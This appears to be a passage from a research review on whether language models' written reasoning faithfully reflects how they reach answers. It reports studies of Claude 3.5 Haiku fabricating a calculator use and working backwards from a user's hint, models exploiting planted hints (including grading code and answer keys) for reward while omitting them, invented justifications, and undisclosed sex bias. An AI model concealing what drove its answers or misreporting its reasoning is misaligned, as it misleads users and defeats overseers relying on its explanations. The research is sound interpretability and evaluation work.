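The intermediate steps in the addition example are numbers, but Lindsey and colleagues also looked for an intermediate fact. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital".

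The graph shows two paths to the answer. On one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other goes directly from Dallas to Austin. So the answer comes from both reasoning and association, as the researchers acknowledge.

To test the longer path, researchers took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. They gave Haiku the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced this, because the prompt still said Dallas. The model also gave the capital, as the rest of the prompt required, rather than some other association with California, such as Los Angeles. In a separate test, suppressing the features that lead the model to name a capital made it complete the sentence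 with something else.

The swap shows that the model *can* use the intermediate step, and the graph suggests that it normally does. How much of the ordinary answer comes from each path is less clear. Swaps also had to be stronger when the replacement was not a US state, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into the path. Still, when the researchers changed one fact inside the model and left the question unchanged, the model gave the answer that followed from the new fact, which is evidence the behavioural tests could not provide.

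### Heads that name the task

For the model to answer "Austin", its internal states must represent both the facts and what the question asks for. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found attention heads that seem to supply the latter. They translated each head's output into the words it most resembles. One head in Llama 3.1 8B produced "cities" and "towns" when given "The capital city of Japan is", and "companies" when given a question about which company makes a product. When the task was to give an antonym, other heads produced "opposite" and "reverse".

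Yang and colleagues call these *lexical task heads*. They compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. To test whether the heads matter, they took the heads' average output from full prompts and inserted it while the model read a prompt containing only the word "Japan". Across 17 simple tasks, this recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance. Output from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

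The heads also help explain why small changes in wording matter so much. In one test, the model's accuracy on antonyms varied by a factor of four depending on the prompt. Prompts that failed tended to activate the task heads more weakly, and strengthening the heads corrected some of the failures. When asked who produces the Bluesmobile, a Dodge car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gave the name of the film. When the examples included "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which could illustrate either a missile's producer or its country, the model answered "America", and the heads for the wrong task were more active.

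This shows how association and context compete, at least in simple lookups. The link from the Bluesmobile to its film is always available, and it determines the answer when the signal for the task is weak. Adding more examples to a prompt generally strengthened that signal, which Yang and colleagues compare to evidence building up under Bayes' rule. The same explanation may not apply to the car wash answers, because the prompts in Yang and colleagues' tasks state or illustrate what is wanted, and nobody has looked for a head that represents an unstated requirement like the one in the car wash question.

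The definition of a task head is also generous. A head qualifies if, in as few as 10% of prompts, one of its ten closest words is on a list for the task. The researchers varied these thresholds and accept that the heads are only part of how a model represents a task. Where the heads recover 10% of performance, something else must explain most of it.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

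Haiku gave its account of carrying after it had answered. Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that Haiku wrote before answering, on an easy calculation and a hard one.

The easy problem required the square root of 0.64. Haiku wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed it computing that. The hard problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out in one step. In one version it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They add that the model may have been doing something their method can't detect.

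In the other version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The solution multiplies the cosine by 5 at the next step, so a cosine of 0.8 would lead to the user's answer:

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, this number came from the suggested answer, 4, and the later multiplication by 5. The written reasoning runs forwards from the cosine to the answer, but the computation ran backwards from the suggested answer. A reader would have little reason to suspect this, since the cosine is about 0.76 (with the angle in radians).

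Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggestion gave clearer evidence and required no access to the network. On the cosine problem, Haiku consistently reasoned its way to whatever answer the user had proposed. On the square root problem, it sometimes wavered but always ended with the correct answer. So Haiku's written reasoning was faithful only on the problem it could solve.

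Working backwards can be a sensible way to plan. When asked for a second line to rhyme with "grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before beginning the line, then wrote towards the chosen word. When the researchers inserted a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can plan beyond it. Working backwards was a problem in the cosine example because the model presented a number chosen to fit its conclusion as evidence for it.

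This is one artificial prompt, and the researchers suspected beforehand what they would find. Measuring how often models do this requires larger tests that plant suggested answers in many problems. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the suggestion, because that depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method takes those attention patterns as given. A follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added the missing attention computations and confirmed some hypotheses that the team couldn't test earlier.

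Longer reasoning is a bigger obstacle. According to Anthropic, understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, while current models may write thousands of words before they answer.

### Do internal states follow the written steps?

It takes less work to test whether a model's internal states differ from one kind of reasoning step to another than to trace the whole computation. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, ran this test on mathematical solutions written by three models, the largest of which was Gemma 4 31B. They had GPT-5 sort passages into eight operations, such as recalling a formula, drawing a deduction or doing arithmetic. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to identify the operation.

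The probe's score was how often it ranked a passage of the right kind above a passage of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. On new passages from Qwen3-8B it scored 0.94. The probe may have been picking up vocabulary, since "therefore" suggests a deduction and digits suggest arithmetic. A classifier given only the words in a passage scored 0.85, so vocabulary indicates a lot about a passage's kind. A classifier given only the passage's position in the solution scored 0.72.

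The team tried several ways to control for word choice. The probe still scored 0.92 on passages containing words typical of a *different* operation, and about the same on passages dense with digits and symbols. The model's internal states for a single common token also differed depending on the operation, most clearly in the middle layers. When the researchers blocked the model's attention from the first token of a step to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for the operation weakened, so it depended partly on the preceding reasoning.

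These controls make it hard to argue that the models register only individual words. They don't show that the states contain information beyond what is in the text. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the passages, so a good enough reader can recover the operation from the words and their order, whereas the 0.85 comes from a classifier that ignores order. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 passages.

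Jeong and colleagues call the match between text and internal states "faithful", but that match does not show that an explanation is faithful to how the model got its answer. A model can represent a sentence as arithmetic without having used that arithmetic to reach the answer. The probe worked nearly as well on steps that contained factual errors (0.96) as on comparable steps without them (0.97), so it detects what kind of step the model is writing, not whether the step is sound. It might well label Haiku's invented cosine as a calculation. Running the probe on similar cases, where the written step is known to have come from the user's hint, would show whether a model's internal states differ between doing a calculation and only writing one down.

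## Cues planted in the question and left out of the explanation

Changing the user's suggested answer was enough to show that Haiku had made up its cosine value, and researchers can run the same kind of test on any model. They ask a question twice, once with an added cue that shouldn't affect the answer, and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue.

### Influence and mention

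A cue has *influence* if adding it changes the model's answer, and it gets a *mention* if the explanation refers to it. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) inserted single words into questions that ask whether one sentence follows from another. One of these words, "joyous", had influence and got a mention. Given a text about a carriage pulled by four horses, Llama 2 70B wrote that the horses "could be scrawny or not". When the text called the horses "joyous", the model's prediction shifted sharply, and it explained that joyous horses are not scrawny.

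*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes a contrasting case. Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. It judged that the text left open whether the man was outdoors, since he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors and explained that sweeping the ground implies it. The man was sweeping the ground in the first version too, so the explanation left out the word that had changed the model's answer.

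A simple score is the share of influential cues that the explanations mention. But an explanation that repeated the whole question would score 100%, because it could not miss a word. A better score also counts the cues that had no influence. Here are invented counts for 100 inserted words:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 |
| Answer stayed the same | 5 | 75 |

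Siegel and colleagues' measure, the Phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence and mention. It multiplies the two cells where they agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 1,100 / 1,600 = 0.69

A Phi-CCT score of 1 means that the explanations mention every influential word and no others. Suppose a wordier model mentions 15 of the 20 influential words and 60 of the other 80. The simple score is 75% for both models, but the wordier model's Phi-CCT is 0, because it is just as likely to mention a word that had no influence as one that did.

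The correlation also depends on how often the inserted words change the answer, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. If only one inserted word in 100 changed the answer, the first model's mention rates would give a Phi-CCT of 0.27 instead of 0.69. On one set of common-sense sentences, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer.

Siegel and colleagues studied 75 models and found that the larger models in a family gave more faithful explanations. They warn that they used ordinary tasks, where a word that influences a model's answer is usually also a reasonable one to cite in the explanation. For example, "joyous" is a fair reason to doubt that a horse is scrawny. A harder test uses cues that nobody would cite as a reason.

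### Hints about the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted such cues in prompts. One was a pattern in the solved examples that often begin a prompt, such as the right option always being (A). Another was a suggested answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these cues systematically swayed models on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and that the chains of thought did not mention them. The omission is unsurprising if models learn to explain by imitating explanations, since people rarely justify an answer by saying that the last few answers were also (A).

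Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In three of them, the user suggested an answer, an earlier reply in the conversation showed the model supposedly choosing it, or a black square marked it. The other three put the answer in data tags, in grading code, or in a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to it.

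When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its explanation mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rate modestly before it levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn reward, their explanations mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so the omissions were probably not due to a lack of space.

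### Newer models and different judges

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 exam questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and Young counted the hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56% and 81%.

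DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to discuss them, but the judge matters as well. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the same cases went through three methods. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%. Adding a panel of three models to decide the cases without such phrases gave 82.6%, against 69.7% for Sonnet. The gap between the last two depended heavily on the hint:

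| Source of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in data tags | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

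The phrase search looks for any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds passes the phrase search but may fail Sonnet's test. The choice of method also changes the ranking: Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. A rate from one study therefore can't be compared with a rate from another unless both used the same judge.

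The most recent rerun, a LessWrong post titled *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A person designed the experiments, and an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. All 30 models sometimes followed wrong hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used hints. Among the Claude models, Fable 5 followed them most often. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow hints and rarely mentioned them, whereas the older GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often.

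That apparent decline may not be real. The newest closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, and the full text could mention a hint that the summary omits. Improvement is just as hard to establish. The post's researchers could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1, and part of the reason seems to be that the result depends on which model judges the transcripts. With Claude 3 Opus, a model from the time of the original study, as the judge, the rate of acknowledgement was close to the published one. The rate was far higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts.

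All 30 models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap is an artefact, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try without any help, and the test then attributes the change to the hint. After the researchers dropped questions where this could happen, the gap was still 19 points. This may be because a correct hint can lead a model to a sound argument that stands without it, while a wrong hint has to override whatever the model had worked out, which makes the answer harder to justify without mentioning the hint. The post did not test this explanation.

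### The reasoning and the answer shown to the reader

Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint. In the cases where a model had followed a hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, in both texts 32.4%, in neither 11.8%, and only in the answer 0.5%.

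The clearest example is a medical question about diabetic patients. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favoured the option about infection, because high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth. The hint pointed to a different option, that mineral deposits are less likely to form on these patients' catheters. The model chose the hinted option and explained that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits. This explanation sounds convincing, but it appeared nowhere in the model's reasoning, and the model evidently wrote it to support a choice it had made because of the hint.

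Few of the cases are like this, and the 55.4% figure does not reliably show how often models mislead their readers. In most cases from the models with the widest gaps, the answer was a single letter, because the prompt had asked for exactly one option. These answers left out the hint because they contained no explanation. The word lists also included ordinary terms such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint.

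### What an omission means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, and a short text has to leave most of it out. An explanation that omits the professor may still describe other considerations that affected the answer.

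They reasoned that if a model omits the hint only because explanations are selective, it should mention the hint sooner or later when it explains itself repeatedly. They measured how often at least one of several attempts mentioned it. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint from a professor, the figure reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. For answers hidden in data tags or marked with black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the figure for any of the three models.

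The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts whatever the reason for the omissions. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance over 16 attempts would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89

A reader normally sees only one explanation, and 87% of the time it would not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random variation of this sort should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but the growth differed. However, random variation would also produce a nearly flat curve for a hint that the model almost never mentions. The result shows that Gemma can cite the professor but not why it usually doesn't.

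Their more general point, that an omission is not a lie, is right. These tests can't show that a model meant to hide anything, and what an incomplete explanation does include may be accurate. Some explanations, however, contain falsehoods. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier findings of models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one. Even an incomplete explanation with no falsehoods can mislead if it leaves out what decided the answer. Someone who reads a page of chemistry supporting option B will trust it more than they would if they knew that the model had preferred C until a professor's name appeared.

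A model might also leave out a cue because the reader already knows about it. If a user writes "I think the answer is A", repeating this may be pointless, and people often omit such things. This is a good defence of some omissions, but it works less well for a pattern in the examples, which the user may never have noticed, and it can't excuse the invented account of diabetic patients' urine. It also doesn't fit the professor hint in Young's data, because nearly all the chains of thought mentioned the professor. The methods disagreed about whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion.

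The cues are artificial. Hardly anyone pastes a stolen answer key into a question, so the rates are weak evidence of how often explanations mislead in ordinary use. But the same gap appears in more realistic tests. Siegel and colleagues describe later work that compared pairs of hiring, loan and university admission cases to find biases that the explanations did not mention. Across eight leading models, these included familiar biases, such as gender and race, and less expected ones, such as the formality of an applicant's writing.

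### Do the written steps affect the answer?

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint might still influence the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by taking reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint without mentioning it, and inserting that reasoning after the original question, which contained no hint. When the hint had come from a professor, the probability of the hinted answer rose in all three small models, so the written steps had passed on some of the hint's effect.

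This is evidence against the view that such steps are always added after the decision and change nothing. But a reader would still see an argument for B with no sign that the hint had biased it. The result also depends on a weak judge, which found only 31% of the mentions that people found in a sample, so some of the explanations it classed as not mentioning the hint may have named the professor and passed the hint on.

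Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach a much more sceptical conclusion about most of the 16 larger models they tested. After a model had reasoned and answered, they deleted one step (a sentence) from its reasoning and asked the question again with the remaining steps included. They called a step *necessary* if deleting it changed the answer. They also gave the model the question with each step on its own, and called a step *sufficient* if the model still gave its original answer. In a third test, they shuffled the steps.

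These are the results for five of the models. The first task was to judge whether a review is positive or negative, and the second was GSM8K, the set of school math problems on which Mirzadeh and colleagues based their own.

| Model | Reviews: necessary steps | Reviews: sufficient steps | Arithmetic: necessary steps | Arithmetic: sufficient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
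| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning mode) | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty also compare accuracy with and without written steps, and use the results to sort reasoning into three types. Reasoning is "genuine" if writing steps improves accuracy and the individual steps matter, "scaffolding" if writing steps improves accuracy but no particular step matters, and "decorative" if writing steps doesn't improve accuracy and no particular step matters. They conclude that most of the models produce decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes steps matter, as in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They inferred from Grok-4's behaviour that its reasoning mode lacked this training, because its developer has not said.

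The low figures are weaker evidence than the word "decorative" suggests, because the model could see the question in every test. GPT-5.4 can recognize that a review reading "very, very slow" is negative without five sentences of analysis. If deleting a sentence leaves the answer unchanged, the model can reach that answer without it, but the sentence may still have played a part the first time. Steps seem to matter more when the sentiment is harder to work out. In three of the models whose steps were supposedly decorative, 28% to 35% of steps were necessary when the reviews contained conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, compared with 3% to 18% when the reviews had a single clear signal.

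Redundant reasoning also looks decorative in this test. If each of two steps establishes the answer, a model can lose either one and still get the answer from the other. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain GPT-5.4's 0.1%, because the model would need at least a thousand independent lines of argument, but two would be enough.

The high figures have a more serious problem. A review can receive only two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would repeat its original verdict about half the time. When shown a single step, o4-mini repeated it 1.6% of the time. A model that could see the review would be very unlikely to reverse nearly all its verdicts. More likely, the scoring program could not find a verdict in many of the replies and counted them as changes. This fault would make every step look necessary and none sufficient, which is the pattern that Basu and Chakraborty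 call genuine reasoning.

The same problem may affect their evidence for scaffolding. Kimi K2.5 scored 96% on the arithmetic problems with written steps and 2% without. But it also scored only 0% to 3% on reviews without written steps, far below chance, so format is a likelier explanation than inability, even though the researchers tried three wordings. They found one such fault in a task of sorting news by topic, where correcting the scoring program cut Claude Opus's share of necessary steps from 73% to 3.5%. The differences between models are therefore uncertain, and the study's results don't show whether reinforcement learning makes written steps matter more.

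### Rewarding explanations that name the cue

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to give faithful explanations. As cues, they planted either a random word or a suggestion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might answer "to be helpful". If the text says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, it might answer "to take credit", and its explanation should then mention the secrecy. During reinforcement learning, an explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential cue or left out one without influence, and 0 otherwise. Half of the cues had influence, so a model that always or never mentioned the cue would earn the reward only half the time.

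The models' Phi-CCT scores began near zero. After training on random words, Llama reached 0.54 and Qwen 0.40 on new examples of the same tasks. After training on suggestions, the reported scores were 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. Scores also improved on datasets the models had not trained on, where the best was 0.69. The explanations became shorter, mainly when the model detected no influence, and they did not copy more of the question.

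In a separate experiment, the team trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still failed to mention the cues they could now detect. Identifying an influence and mentioning it in an explanation seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size. The paper gives the same pair of scores for suggestions, 0.66 and 0.61, in both experiments. Such a match is unlikely, so one pair may be a copying error.

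The gains barely carried over to a new kind of cue. Llama scored 0.18 on suggestions after training only on random words. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training Llama on suggestions did not help it with random words. Cheah and colleagues take the 0.18 as a hint that Llama had learned something general about connecting influence with disclosure. The effect is small, and they say they can't explain why it appeared only in Llama.

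The high scores for suggestions may not require much self-knowledge either. A teacher's suggestion that changed the model's answer will usually match that answer, and the model can see both. It could therefore score well by mentioning the teacher whenever the two agree, and an outsider who knew nothing about the model could apply the same rule. No equivalent rule exists for random words, which would explain why the training did not transfer to them. The team's checks for copying and shortened explanations would not detect this strategy. A better check would include many suggestions that match the answer the model had already given, so that agreement no longer indicated influence.

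It is also unclear how much of the improvement was in the explanations. The researchers labelled cues as influential or not before training and did not update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from the models' answers changing to match the old labels. Recomputing influence at every step would remove this problem, and they suggest trying it next.

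## Whether a model's explanation helps predict its next answer

A planted cue tests an explanation against one influence that researchers chose in advance. In ordinary use, nobody knows beforehand what will sway a model, and people who read its explanation often want to know how it will handle the next case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call an explanation's ability to do this *simulatability*, because the observer tries to simulate the model.

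Mayne and colleagues object that planted cues can test explanations only while they influence models' answers. If a professor's opinion doesn't affect a model's answer, the explanation has no influence to disclose, so the tests become less informative as models improve. They still work to some extent, since all 30 models in the recent rerun of the hint tests followed some wrong hints. But a model could follow no hints and still explain its ordinary answers badly. Prediction tests would still work on that model, because ordinary answers always depend on something.

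### From one patient to the next

One of the test questions describes a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that is not typical of heart disease. His blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar are normal, and exercise does not bring on angina. The model under test answers that he doesn't have heart disease. Its explanation lists the type of pain and the lack of angina during exercise first, then his normal blood pressure and cholesterol.

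A second patient differs from the first only in having high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol. A different model, the predictor, predicts what the first model will answer about him. It makes one prediction from the first patient's description and the first model's answer about that patient, and another with the first model's explanation added. The researchers then ask the first model about the second patient and check both predictions against its answer.

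The score doesn't depend on whether either man has heart disease, because a model can faithfully explain a bad judgement. None of the models got more than 61% of the heart disease cases right.

Explanations have less room to help when the predictor is already accurate without them. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

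If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is

0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33

so they have removed a third of its errors. A rise from 0.90 to 1.00 is also ten points, but it gives a gain of 1 because no errors remain. If explanations make the predictions worse, the gain is negative.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers, and paired records differ in at most two features. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Pairing existing records avoids the impossible people that can result when a model edits the questions. One such edit created a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

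### How much the explanations helped

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows seven of the models, with accuracy averaged over five predictors.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
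| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Among the Qwen models, the gain from seeing an explanation rose with each increase in model size, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a slightly larger gain than the two bigger Gemma models, and the closed models showed no clear trend. Longer reasoning before the answer made little difference. The Qwen models' explanations for the user, which averaged 135 words, were more useful than their chains of thought, which averaged 722. This may be because the prompt asked for the explanations to name the important factors.

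Part of the gain may have little to do with the models' real reasons. Without an explanation, the predictors predicted too many changes in the answer. When the first model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39% of the time, compared with 12 to 20% when they had the explanation. Any explanation that made the first answer sound well founded could reduce this mistake. The two strongest predictors made it least often. Explanations raised their accuracy by only about five points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, but still removed nearly a quarter of their errors.

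Helping to predict a model's answers is also easier than accurately describing how it computes them. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed that it had "carried the 1", and an observer could use that claim to predict its answer to any sum it gets right, because the school method and Haiku's own method give the same total. The test can show that an explanation identifies the facts an answer depends on, but not that it correctly describes how the network combines them. For a decision about a patient or a loan, a reader usually wants to know which facts it depends on.

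### Explanations borrowed from another model

A good explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman with low pay and at most two years at her company would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, while Claude put most weight on her low pay and junior position for her age and degree. The second question described a similar woman with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude again predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, but wrongly when given the other model's.

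On average the difference was much smaller. Models' own explanations gave gains of 30 to 36%, depending on the family, while explanations from other models that gave the same answer produced gains of 28 to 33%. Models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and this held in all five families, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. So another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of what a predictor learns from an explanation seems to be information that any competent model would include when explaining the same answer.

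Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining tenth to self-knowledge. If a model's explanation is more informative than a stronger model's, it probably contains something the stronger model couldn't work out from the question and answer. One possible source is the model's private chain of thought, which other models can't read. It can't be the only source, because the Gemma models don't write a chain of thought and still had an advantage, though the smallest. When GPT-5.2's reasoning was switched off, its own explanations still beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 8.9 points.

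The explanation may also have helped cause the answer. Some prompts asked for the explanation first, and others asked for the answer first. A model that has just written that short tenure is the main risk may answer accordingly, which requires no self-knowledge. Comparing the two orders would show how much this matters.

The explanation may also reflect the model's associations about employees rather than anything about the model itself. If the model associates short tenure with leaving, it will mention tenure in its explanation and rely on tenure again in the next case, so the explanation still helps a reader predict the next answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar objection to earlier work, that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself.

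The two conditions may also have used different predictors. According to the main text, the predictors came from outside the families of both models involved, but the formulas in the appendix exclude different predictors in each condition. Explanations helped some predictors much more than others, so a mismatch could account for part of such a small difference.

### Refusing to swerve, then swerving

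In one of the driving dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. Each group consists of two doctors, an executive and one other person.

GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally better than swerving into people, and that even pedestrians who cross illegally deserve protection. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, with the women in the car and the men crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same two answers, after citing a "principle of not taking active measures" to cause harm.

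In both versions the models chose the outcome in which the men die. A preference for sparing women would produce both answers, whereas a principle against swerving would produce only the first. Neither explanation mentioned the sex of the people at risk. This is the same kind of failure as the invented account of diabetic patients in the hint tests, but here nobody planted a cue. Each model answered each version only once, so a model that was close to undecided could have switched by chance.

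Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors guess wrongly when they have it. The share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. If five predictors were each wrong 20% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all five would be wrong together in only

0.2⁵ = 0.0003

or 0.03% of cases. The errors therefore cluster heavily on particular questions. The explanation may have misled everyone, but the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without it, so some of these may simply be cases where the model's answer was hard to guess.

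Mayne and colleagues tested which features were linked to highly misleading explanations. For each feature, they divided the rate of such explanations when the two questions differed in that feature by the rate when they didn't, so a ratio of 1 means the feature made no difference. In the income questions, the ratio was close to 1 for race, sex and age, about 1.3 for occupation, and higher for education (the paper gives both 1.4 and 1.6). In the questions about whether breast cancer would return, it was 1.8 for radiation therapy. The team concludes that the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the relevant facts, and were not generally hiding social bias.

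The ratios don't quite support that conclusion. If race seldom changes a model's answer, explanations that never mention race will seldom mislead a predictor, and the ratio will stay near 1 even if the explanations omit race every time it does change the answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained this mainly by her occupation. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman in the same job. The first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both differed between the two women, the case doesn't show which one mattered.

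Explanations also helped least on moral questions. The average gain was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the driving dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions significantly worse. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%.

### Influences that the explanations leave out

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) looked for such omissions directly. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man of 54 and a woman of 26 for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations in either version mentioned sex.

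Matton and colleagues searched for influences nobody had suspected by having GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They then measured how far each change shifted a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited that concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, which makes it much like the Phi-CCT.

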